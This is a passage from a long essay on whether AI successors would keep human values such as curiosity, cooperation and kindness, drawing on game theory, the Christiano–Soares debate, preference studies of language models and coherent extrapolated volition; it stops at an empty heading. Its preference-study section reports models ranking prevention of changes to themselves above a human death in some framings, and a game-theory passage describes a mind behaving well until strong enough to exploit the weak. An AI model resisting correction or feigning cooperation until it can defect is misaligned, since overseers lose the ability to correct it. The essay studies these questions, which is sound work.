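The best answer came from a commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, who argued by analogy with engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but it doesn't follow that every change to an engine's design will make it fail. Engineers who understand engines can change the design safely, though random changes will break it. In the same way, beings who love fun can keep fun in the world by deliberately making other beings who love it.

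This shows that the fragility of value is not a reason to reject all change, because changes that someone guides toward good ends may preserve what matters. But it answers only part of the objection, because nobody guided most of the past changes in human values. No one planned the decline of dueling or the rise of romantic marriage, and few people think modern life has lost what matters. A defender of fragility could say that shared human biology limited these changes, and that AI has no such limits. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think this way and underrate culture. If he is right about culture, then either the drift of human values is more dangerous than most people think or the drift of AI values is less so, and either would reduce the difference between our descendants and machines.

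Hanson thinks people can reasonably doubt three claims: that joy is rare, that past training predicts nothing, and that all influence over AI must come early. Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025), agrees that the rarity of joy is open to doubt, but he can imagine worlds that he would assign no value even though they were full of subjectively happy minds. He says the book does not make so strong a claim about training. He agrees with the book about influence, and expects humans to lose it quickly once AI is sufficiently superhuman.

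How well training predicts what a mind will want matters for fragility because it affects whether a successor's errors would be small or wild. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's essay, argued that the human taste for ice cream was predictable. Evolution gave animals simple detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and a detector that checks only a few features will also respond to an artificial stimulus that has them. Engineers might foresee similar failures in AI. Erich Grunewald, another commenter, replied that the theory works for ice cream but would hardly have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. His examples make human wants look unpredictable, but many people are glad these things exist, so an unpredictable want isn't necessarily worthless.

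A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that octopuses' lives meant much less to him than human lives but more than tiny paperclips, so a future shaped by another evolved species would probably not be almost worthless. Anyone who disagrees has to say how quickly value falls off among our relatives and ancestors, such as chimpanzees and *Homo erectus*. Each generation of our ancestors differed only slightly from the one before it, so there is no obvious point where value could have dropped from nearly everything to nearly nothing. The reader added that if other animals aren't as worthless as paperclips, some kinds of AI might not be either.

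Another reader accepted the harsh conclusion that a civilization of intelligent octopuses with art, music and science would contain nothing of value by human standards, because no humans would be there to value it. This position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the same art and science would be valuable if our distant descendants made them after becoming just as different from us.

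The chimpanzee question is less damaging if it concerns only the animals' worth, since a valuable being need not produce a valuable future. But a universe arranged to satisfy chimpanzees' wants would presumably contain many chimpanzees who groomed one another, played and ate well, and most people would prefer it to a universe of paperclips. So value seems to fall gradually as minds become less like ours, at least among animals with feelings. Yudkowsky's claim that any future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth" is too strong here, unless he means almost nothing compared with the best possible future.

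### A narrow target for humans too

However, most human futures may also have almost no value compared with the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. By their measure, a future has less than half the value of the best one if getting it for certain would be worse than a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

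They then imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, living in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. Most people would be delighted by it. But about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, a civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the best feasible future. The utopia might also follow the wrong theory of well-being or mistreat its digital minds. If it instead treated them fairly and let them vote, they could soon outnumber humans and control society. People who think that human values are distinctively important would regard this peaceful succession as the loss of almost everything of value.

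A less demanding standard would hold that there is some limit to how much good a civilization can do, and that a happy solar system is already close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views easygoing, find them surprisingly hard to construct, and conclude that most plausible views are fussy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, aliens included, our own contribution is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to our resources. If the limit applies only to what our civilization adds, and good and bad are counted separately, then one star's worth of misery among 10²² flourishing stars can be enough to spoil the result. If the bad is subtracted from the good before the limit applies, most futures do well. But then adding a single happy solar system to a universe with exactly as much bad as good can take it from worthless to mostly great, which seems absurd.

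A weak point in their argument is its high standard of comparison. On the views they find plausible, we should prefer a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitive. Someone who refuses the gamble may reasonably doubt the theories that imply we should take it, even without a tidy alternative theory.

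If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, fragility is a poor reason to favor humans simply because they are human. People who drift into a comfortable future without aiming at the best one would miss it, just as an AI would. Fragility is a reason to favor whichever successor is most likely to find out what is best and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow in a footnote that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. The reflective moralist fits this description. Yudkowsky could accept all this and still say that an AI with unintended values is far less likely than humans to be aiming in the right direction.

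As with the paperclip maker's workers, a tiny fraction of the best possible future can still be a vast amount of good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse adds that our world, even with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve only such a fraction. So the strange society could be worth almost nothing compared with the best future and still be better than anything that has happened so far.

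## Whether cooperation, curiosity and sociality arise in any intelligent being

If intelligence brought the most important human values with it, nobody would need to pass them on to a successor. People who expect this usually argue that such values are useful. They say an intelligent being has to learn about the world, so it will be curious, and has to deal with others, so it will learn to cooperate and perhaps to care about them. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), a page in the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists several arguments of this kind, including that an AI would come to value fairness because cheats miss out on trade. In this debate, a trait is convergent if minds with very different goals and histories would all tend to acquire it.

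Arguments that any intelligent being would develop cooperation, curiosity or sociality need two steps. The trait must be useful for nearly any goal, and minds that find it useful must come to want it for its own sake. A successor that explored only because knowledge helped it make paperclips could learn a great deal and still fill the universe with paperclips.

### How much exploring a fixed world needs

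Statisticians study a simplified version of the problem that curiosity solves, called the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a slot machine with several arms, each paying out at its own unknown average rate. Every pull of an inferior arm pays less on average than the best arm would, but a gambler who sticks to one arm may never find the best. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) proved that any method that does well whatever the payouts turn out to be must, over n pulls, try each inferior arm at least about log(n)/I times, where I measures how easily results distinguish that arm from the best one.

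They also found a method that does no more than this. It plays the arm with the best average so far, unless an optimistic estimate for another arm reaches that average. The optimistic estimate for a neglected arm rises slowly as the total number of pulls grows, so the gambler returns to it at longer and longer intervals.

Suppose one arm pays out 50 percent of the time and another 60 percent. By this formula, a gambler with a million pulls should use roughly 680 of them on the worse arm, and a gambler with a trillion pulls roughly 1,350. The second gambler has a million times as many pulls but needs only twice the exploration, because the logarithm of a trillion is twice that of a million. The share of pulls that goes to the worse arm falls from about one in 1,500 to about one in 740 million. The formula describes the limit of very many pulls, but *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed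 Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) proves guarantees for finite numbers of pulls with the same leading term, at least when payouts follow a bell curve.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a successor that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible and can find the best recipe only by trying them. It might spend a million years and an entire galaxy on every plausible kind of cheesecake, never eating the same one twice. Once further improvements became tiny, it would turn all the remaining galaxies into cheesecake made from the best recipe and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would be bored, and it wouldn't care. This is the mind without boredom from *Value is Fragile*, with a period of research added at the start. An observer during the first million years might think it loved novelty, so its early behavior would be poor evidence of what it wanted in the long run.

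### A changing world

These results assume that the payouts never change. If they do, a gambler who has nearly stopped trying the worse arm may not notice when it becomes the better one. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved that when payouts jump at unknown moments, no method can guarantee losses that grow more slowly than the square root of the number of pulls. At that rate, a lifetime a million times longer brings losses about a thousand times larger, compared with twice as large when payouts are fixed. Methods tuned to fixed payouts do far worse when payouts change, with losses that grow almost as fast as the number of pulls.

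Payouts may also change gradually. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) shows that if the total amount of change keeps growing in proportion to time, so do the losses, and the gambler's average payout never approaches the best possible. Old information becomes outdated, which makes further exploration more valuable. This is a good argument that a successor would keep investigating forever, provided the world keeps changing in ways that affect what the successor wants.

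How long an AI keeps exploring depends on its goals. Steel has the same properties in every galaxy, so a paperclip maker that has found the best alloy and shape has little left to learn about paperclips. Rivals could keep it inventing for much longer, since they would be inventing too. Without rivals, it would prefer predictable surroundings, because surprises reduce the number of paperclips it can make. By removing sources of change where it could, it would also remove some of its reasons to explore.

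### Doing curiosity's work without curiosity

Even endless exploration can be purely a means to other goals. A person who notices an odd patch of ground may dig there because she wants to know what is under it. A mind without that curiosity might find from past digs that, say, one odd patch in a thousand hides something worth 2,000 hours of its time. Digging is then worth two hours on average, so the mind digs whenever the job takes less. Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. The mind doesn't need to know what it might find, only how past searches turned out.

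Yudkowsky and Soares think a calculation like this would work better than the human feeling of curiosity. Evolution shaped our curiosity long before science existed, and it often misleads us about what is worth learning. People enjoy the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, but many students are bored by the much more useful mathematics that explains lightning.

A mind without curiosity wouldn't choose to acquire it just because it learned how pleasant curiosity feels. Suppose an AI wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to seek happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that there would be fewer cubes, so it declines. Yudkowsky and Soares compare curiosity, from such a mind's point of view, to a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door, which few people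 would want even though opening car doors is useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI that started out curious might replace the drive with a more efficient calculation, which is hard to reconcile with the argument about the cubes. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would foresee that the change would lead to fewer discoveries made for their own sake, and would refuse it. Replacement is plausible only for an urge that the AI has but doesn't endorse, as a person might be glad to lose the urge to check her phone. So a successor that begins with real curiosity could keep it through any amount of reflection, and the unfeeling explorer is a stable kind of mind. This doesn't explain where the curiosity would come from, though Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may get useful strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did.

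### Cooperation that depends on retaliation

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a standard game-theory model of cooperation between selfish players. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by cheating, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats.

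Now suppose that after every round there is a chance p of another, and that each player cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats forever. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 + 3p + 3p² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − p). A player who cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least one half.

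In a repeated game, selfish players can cooperate indefinitely if they are likely enough to meet again. This supports the idea that intelligent beings tend to converge on cooperation, because the result assumes only that each player wants points. An AI that cared only about making paperclips could cooperate as reliably as a player who cared about others.

The table shows what changes when one side can't retaliate. In the last column, the weaker player keeps cooperating whatever happens, perhaps because the stronger one has left it no choice.

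| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Cheat a partner who retaliates | Cheat a partner who can't retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 30 | 14 | 50 |

Expecting many future rounds gives an agent a reason to cooperate when its partner can retaliate. If the partner can't, cheating gains the agent an extra 2 points in every round, so a long future is a reason to cheat. The ant queen's drones in Soares's parable follow the same rule.

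A successor might be unsure whether the other side could retaliate. With a 90 percent chance of another round, cheating gains 20 points if the partner can't retaliate and loses 16 if it can, so a selfish player will cooperate only if it puts the chance of retaliation above about 56 percent. It might also cooperate for years while it grew stronger, then stop once it thought the chance had fallen below that level. A long record of good behavior toward equals is therefore weak evidence of how a mind will treat those who have become weaker than it is.

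Outsiders can sometimes deter robbery when the victim is too weak to retaliate. If other AIs refuse to trade with anyone who robs the weak, a robber loses their trade. But the outsiders need a reason to refuse. They may fear being next or care about the victims, and the first reason no longer applies once the robber has no equals left.

A stronger player may still cooperate with a helpless one if it cares about the other's welfare for its own sake. Suppose it values each point the other gets as much as w points of its own. Cooperating then gives it 3 + 3w per round and cheating gives it 5, so it cooperates if w is at least two thirds, which is a great deal of concern. If cheating gave only 3.003 points, w = 0.001 would be enough. So slight concern protects the weak only when the powerful gain little by exploiting them.

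### How useful habits became feelings

People seldom calculate whether they will benefit from cooperating. They tip waiters in cities they will never visit again and feed stray cats that can't repay them. In the usual evolutionary account, our ancestors lived in small groups where almost everyone met again, and those who felt gratitude, guilt and fondness did better on average than those who didn't. Animals could not reason about reproductive success, so selection favored feelings that promoted it well enough. People kept these feelings after leaving the conditions that had made them useful.

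Pain may have a similar history. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it began as a reflex that jerked a limb away from damage, and that later animals developed a central signal meaning roughly "don't do that again". Humans came to anticipate and dread that signal. A mind that learned by adjusting its predictions would not need it. If a plan scored worse than expected, the mind would plan differently next time.

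Biologists who think about extraterrestrial life generally expect selection to favor cooperation on other planets too. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that the logic of natural selection would hold on any planet, and that alien animals would live in groups for much the same reasons as animals on Earth. Samuel Levin and colleagues at Oxford make a related argument from the history of complex life, in which genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies and insects into colonies, and each time separate units came to reproduce as one. They reason that complex aliens probably have a similar history, with some mechanism at each level that aligns the interests of the parts.

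This is good evidence for cooperation and much weaker evidence for friendship. The cells of a body cooperate more closely than any two friends, but they aren't fond of one another. Shared interests make fondness unnecessary. A successor made up of a billion copies of one AI with a single goal, such as making paperclips, could also cooperate without fondness, since each copy would already want what the others wanted. Friendship seems to arise among creatures whose interests only partly overlap and who have to win one another over. The strange society is such a case, and it might come about if many AIs with different goals had to live together for a long time.

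An AI successor also needn't have evolved by natural selection. Like selection, training reinforces whatever works, and it could turn useful habits into final values in the same accidental way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that ends up wanting 200 strange things, one of which is code that uses memory elegantly, because that taste once helped it with some other task. They accept that useful traits can become final values, but deny that the resulting list would look much like ours.

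### Slight kindness

In the comments under Soares's post on cosmopolitan values, Christiano asked how likely an AI would be to care a tiny amount about whatever weaker beings happened to exist. By kindness he meant, roughly, the share of its resources that a mind would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He thought humanity's share was well over a millionth, and he read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90 percent confident that an AI's would be under a trillionth. That confidence seemed odd to him, since the one intelligent species we have seen is more than a million times kinder than that.

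A natural objection is that every species would be impressed by its own quirks. Humans wonder whether AIs will like art because humans like it, but our liking it is not a sign that minds in general do. Christiano answered that kindness is different, because any creature about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, so our interest in the question doesn't come from something peculiar to humans.

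Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as our need to trade favors and our habit of using empathy to predict other people. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from this list. If ten separate things each add a little kindness, another species will probably have its own ten, and the total should vary less between species because it has so many sources. He also thought that a mind with many messy desires was more likely to have a kind one among them. If each desire independently has a one in a thousand chance of being kind, a mind with 200 desires has about an 18 percent chance of having at least one kind desire, and a mind with 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. Real desires wouldn't be independent, and nobody knows the chance for each, but the calculation shows how a trait that is rare among desires can be common among complicated minds.

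Soares restated Christiano's reasoning as a series of estimates. Having seen kindness arise once, we might start with a chance of about 50 percent that it would arise again. Evidence that human kindness depended on our particular history might lower this to 10 percent, but shouldn't lower it to 0.1 percent, especially for such weak preferences. Christiano himself thought the counterarguments could bring the chance down to about 50 percent "or even somewhat lower".

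Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what weak beings want. An AI might grant humans their wishes and watch all but the most careful ruin themselves. It might satisfy a baby's present wants without letting the baby grow up. He doubted that even humans were kind in Christiano's sense. If we met a young alien species, he guessed, we would teach it the meaning of friendship, whether or not it had asked. Christiano thought this made an ordinary attitude sound exotic. He argued that people whose help horrifies the recipients usually try something else, and that they don't need a complete theory of the recipients' deepest values to avoid killing them.

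Soares changed his view slightly, coming to think that the argument supported at least a one in 1,000 chance that an unaligned AI would keep existing humans around, though he expected it to warp them in some direction of its own. The estimates in the exchange range from about one in two to one in 1,000, and none is based on measurement.

A single case can be stronger evidence than it looks, provided it is relevant. Someone who treated every possible frequency of kindness as equally likely, and then saw one kind mind, should put the chance that the next mind from the same source is kind at two in three. But human kindness is evidence about AIs only as far as the processes that make them resemble those that made us. Christiano found one difference compelling. Evolution mostly shaped humans while they were too dim to notice when kindness put them at a disadvantage. Developers keep training an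 AI after it has become clever, so if training often rewards unkindness, the AI may lose its kindness. He added that this matters only where kindness is a handicap in training, and much of what companies train for is pleasing people.

A mind that spent a trillionth of its resources on humans might give them wonderful lives. That would matter enormously to them, but it would hardly make the mind a good successor.

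### What current models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues measured the preferences of 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the outcomes in half of them. They then used the answers to fit a score for every outcome and checked whether the scores predicted choices left out of the fitting.

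The scores predicted 92.0 percent of those choices for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest hardly ever preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of their values were alarming, such as rating lives in some countries above lives in others. Larger models' values were also more alike. This could be because intelligence leads minds toward the same values, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect it is because the models learned from overlapping collections of text.

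The values were also easy to change. When the researchers trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. If capable minds tend toward certain values, that tendency was weak in this model, although a small model isn't a fair test of what a highly intelligent one would do.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such scores reflect the model itself or the situation in which it is asked. They gave five models the same choices, either plainly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which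 a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. A mind whose concern for human life depends on the genre it is writing in may not have a settled final value about it.

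A preference can also be consistent without motivating action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured the preferences of seven models and found their choices highly consistent. The models then did writing tasks framed as contests. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models, which did not know the prize, judged the entries. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, about what chance would give.

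The models' ordinary likes didn't affect their work, even though the models were able to try harder. When the instructions stressed how much good performance mattered, their entries won 76.8 percent of the time. An aversion to obvious harm did affect the work, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no cause attached. Humans who care about a cause often work harder for it, but these models showed no sign of doing so.

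The result closest to curiosity and boredom comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 models chose between tasks and then carried out the one they had chosen. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, models picked the shorter one more often for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was larger in more capable models, though this trend was weaker without Google's Gemini models. Nobody had set out to train this preference, and if anything, developers reward models for doing tedious work well.

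In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them preferred questions that invited the kind of writing they did when given free time, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. They preferred questions in a distressed tone and avoided obscene ones. When two questions were otherwise alike, they chose the one whose honest answer would be unwelcome only about one time in seven.

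These are the first signs of something like boredom and helpfulness in systems that nobody designed to be bored. They are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues define a preference only as a stable disposition to choose, so their results leave open whether the models feel anything. The free-time questions were built backward from the models' own free writing, and a model may favor them simply because it produces their answers most easily. All 20 models also learned from human writing, which is full of complaints about tedious work, so the experiments can't distinguish a dislike of tedium that comes with intelligence from one the models learned from us.

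### Whether training draws from all possible minds

Much of the case for expecting alien values treats an AI's mind as a draw from all possible minds. The argument is that a mind can be effective in a vast number of ways, few of which include curiosity or kindness as humans know them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think that too few of the ways an AI could do well in training would turn out well. The conclusion that an AI would have alien values follows if training selects among those ways more or less blindly.

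Current language models learn first from human text, and their developers then reward them for being helpful and avoiding harm. Whatever values result come from a small region of the space of possible minds, near people who write. In that respect, an AI may be more like us than an alien that evolved on another planet, though the alien would have a body, kin and perhaps a childhood. Christiano made the same point about kindness, since models imitate people who are often kind, in a setting that rewards kindness to humans.

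Minds similar to ours include bad ones, since a system that can continue anyone's sentences can continue a tyrant's. A successor that cared about outsiders only as much as the average person in history did might be kind to its own group and to nobody else. People also have something like the distaste for unwelcome truths that Wang and colleagues measured, and a successor with enough of it might comfort people when it should warn them.

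Developers also train models after the imitation stage, increasingly by rewarding results, such as a proof that checks or a program that runs, regardless of the reasoning behind them. Christiano's worry about kindness as a handicap applies to this later training, which favors curiosity, persistence and cooperation with useful partners only where they help produce results. The more it shapes a successor's character, the less we can infer about that character from the successor's start in human text. An AI that learned only from results, with no human text, might be close to the blind draw that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The chess engine Stockfish, which they cite, beats the best humans without being happy to win, though a program that only plays chess is weak evidence about general minds.

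Even a successor that began with curiosity and kindness might not keep them, since AIs that devoted no resources to either could outgrow those that did. Christiano thinks this pressure would matter little if a mind devoted only a trillionth of its resources to them. A little kindness may therefore survive, but his argument gives less reason to expect a successor to stay kind enough to devote most of its galaxies to other beings' lives.

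## Whether human values, fully thought through, would look alien to us

A successor can keep human values only if those values are well defined. People contradict one another and themselves, and hardly anyone wants today's opinions to govern the far future. Writers who want a successor's values to be continuous with human values therefore usually mean the values humans would have on reflection, and nobody knows what those are.

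### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to define fully thought-through human values is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want his volition. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, or were better in ways they would choose themselves.

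The AI would extrapolate the volition of all humanity in steps. It would first ask what people would want if they knew more and thought faster and better. For example, a man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might see, after another week of thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. Next it would ask what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. Finally, the AI would ask what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", so it would model them influencing one another rather than model each person thinking alone.

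Then it would combine the results. If people's development depends on choices they haven't made yet, it would leave those choices open. If their wishes conflict, it would weigh strength and clarity as well as numbers, so 10 percent of humanity with a strong, settled preference might block 60 percent with a weak, confused one. People's extrapolated selves would also decide which of their desires should count, and they could replace the procedure or shut it down.

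Yudkowsky recognized that extrapolating people's values might lead far from their present opinions. A person would readily agree with a short extrapolation once someone explained it. Longer ones would seem obvious only after much education and argument, and she would find the most distant "blankly incomprehensible". He suggested giving the more distant volitions more weight in deciding what to forbid than in deciding what to require. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

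He also expected that even a good future would contain something that horrified us. He thought that if Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. But the judge would have to tell horror at moral progress from horror at a disaster, and the two may feel the same.

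The AI might also find that humanity's wishes don't form a coherent whole. In that case, Yudkowsky wanted it to stop safely. He hoped the wishes would cohere, because he thought those of people who hate each other would cancel out, while those of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would add up. Yet he admitted that 80 percent of people might still be selfish after their values were extrapolated, and might vote for a rule that let anyone create minds on a computer and torture them.

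### Choosing how to reflect

Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable ways of starting the procedure might lead to different final versions, each best by its own standard. He was content with any that produced a nice place to live. Carlsmith, writing about idealized values in general, thinks this is a more serious problem than Yudkowsky did.

If a mind has one fixed goal, as the paperclip maker does, reflection can only improve its choice of means. Human wants conflict with one another, and reflection has to settle those conflicts. For an anti-realist, there is no further fact about which way of settling them is correct, so nobody can test a way of reflecting by checking whether it reaches the right answer.

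Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing among tiny mirrors, computing something for which ordinary Joe has no concept. It is loosely like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe would rather make a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Ordinary Joe would agree if he became galaxy Joe. But if a novel turned an altruist into an egoist, he would also approve of the change afterward, so later approval can't show whether a person has gained insight or changed for the worse.

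Giving a person all the facts would not settle what she values. If some facts can't show her what to want for its own sake, the rest won't either, and the order in which she learns them may affect what she ends up valuing. We could let her choose how to reflect, but she may be just as torn about that, and some people would choose to shut out unwelcome facts. Asking what she would choose after reflecting is circular, because someone whom a cult had brainwashed into loving paperclips would recommend the brainwashing. Reflection also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of her thinking for a thousand years could settle what she values, it is hard to say why a hundred copies thinking for a million years shouldn't overrule them.

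Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt a defender's hope that most sensible procedures for reflection lead to the same place. People agree today about goods such as health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim, and the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. People have also reflected very little so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from one spot and are still close together after ten meters. Two walkers whose headings differ by 10 degrees are less than 2 meters apart at that point, but more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, wanting only the greatest total of pleasure over pain, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

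Partial agreement among a person's idealized selves is easier to expect than full agreement. Carlsmith doubts that any of his plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, even if they disagreed about galaxy Joe's mirrors. So without knowing which future was best, he could be fairly confident that doing those things would be a mistake by his own standards. This supports Yudkowsky's preference for letting distant volitions forbid things before letting them require things.

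### Agreement in ordinary cases, divergence at the extremes

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) explains why people who seem to share a value may not. Scandinavian countries rank happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people's lives are. Two people can therefore have different concepts of happiness without noticing, because both will say that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

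Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who put moral rules first agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. He compares their systems to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then go to opposite ends of the map. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might fill it with people singing hymns in jeweled cubes. The believer would find the rats abominable, not just second-best to her heaven.

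The divergence also happens within one person. Someone who has always followed several moral principles at once will dislike any outcome that satisfies only one of them. Alexander concludes that there may be no way to carry his own morality to the extremes without betraying large parts of what he means by it.

Bentham's Bulldog illustrates the problem with totalism and critical-level views. A totalist scores a world of N people, each with welfare w, as N × w. A critical-level theorist scores it as N × (w − c), where c is the level of welfare a life must exceed to add value. If the number of people is fixed, the two scores always differ by N × c, so the theories rank every outcome identically. They agree about curing diseases, ending famines and most of what governments do for people who already exist.

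They can disagree once someone can choose how many people will exist. The table uses invented figures and a threshold of 10, and assumes that the same resources can support either a few very good lives or ten thousand times as many that are barely worth living.

| World | Number of lives | Welfare of each | Totalist's score | Critical-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, splendid lives | 1 billion | 100 | 100 billion | 90 billion |
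| Many, meager lives | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion | −90 trillion |

By the totalist's standards, the critical-level theorist's ideal has 1 percent of the value possible, which matches the figure Bentham's Bulldog suggests. By critical-level standards, the totalist's ideal is worse than an empty universe, by a margin a thousand times as large as the one by which the smaller world is better than an empty universe. The two theorists would still disagree sharply if the threshold were 1 instead of 10, because the crowded world would then be worth nothing and the smaller one 99 billion. People whose thresholds differed by 1 point, on a scale where a splendid life scores 100, would have no reason to notice the difference until they were deciding how to populate a galaxy.

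One commenter on Alexander's essay proposed a cautious rule, which scales the competing moral views so that they roughly agree about ordinary cases and then chooses the future whose lowest score on any of them is highest. In the table, this rule selects the few splendid lives, which neither theorist would call a disaster. But the totalist would object that it gives up 99 percent of the value she thinks achievable, the same share she would lose if the critical-level theorist made the choice alone.

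### Paperclippers to one another

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks what these differences imply if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks. He uses "deep atheism" for a fundamental distrust of nature and bare intelligence as sources of goodness. Yudkowsky still trusts human hearts, and Carlsmith asks why the distrust shouldn't extend to them.

Some of his friends would happily accept endless repetition of the best experience, or blissful lives inside a simulation. Yudkowsky thinks either would ruin the future, so if these friends kept their views on reflection, they would be "paperclippers" relative to him. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize pleasure, might also split over slightly different recipes for perfect bliss, with some filling the universe with what Carlsmith calls hedonium-1 and others with hedonium-2. Selfish people differ more obviously, since Bob wants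 good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

Yudkowsky explains AI misalignment partly by pointing out that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. Soares adds that the first AIs' minds will be a mess, and that small details will decide how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that both points apply to humans, whose minds are also a mess. The extremal Goodhart argument, he adds, also applies between members of the same species. It holds that strong optimization separates a measure from what it once tracked.

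Reading a book, falling in love, and perhaps even indigestion can slightly change a person's values. If every slight change is ruinous, people can't trust their own future selves any more than they can trust others, and the only safe dictator is the person they are at this moment. Carlsmith offers this as a reductio and doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky, who believes that many humans would do far better with the universe than fill it with paperclips.

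Someone who accepts that belief has to give up part of the argument against AI. If value survives the differences between Carlsmith and his friends, it tolerates some error, and an AI that learned its values from people might fall within that tolerance even though the paperclip maker doesn't. A defender of fragility can reply that humans have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, so their values will converge when they reflect. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended, and the walkers' 10 degrees suggest that even small initial differences could prevent convergence.

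He draws a different lesson about power. People get along now partly because laws, rivals and limited means keep them from finding out what each would do as ruler of the universe. On this view, the frightening thing about AI is that one mind could have total control, and making that mind human would remove only some of the danger.

### Whether kindness survives reflection

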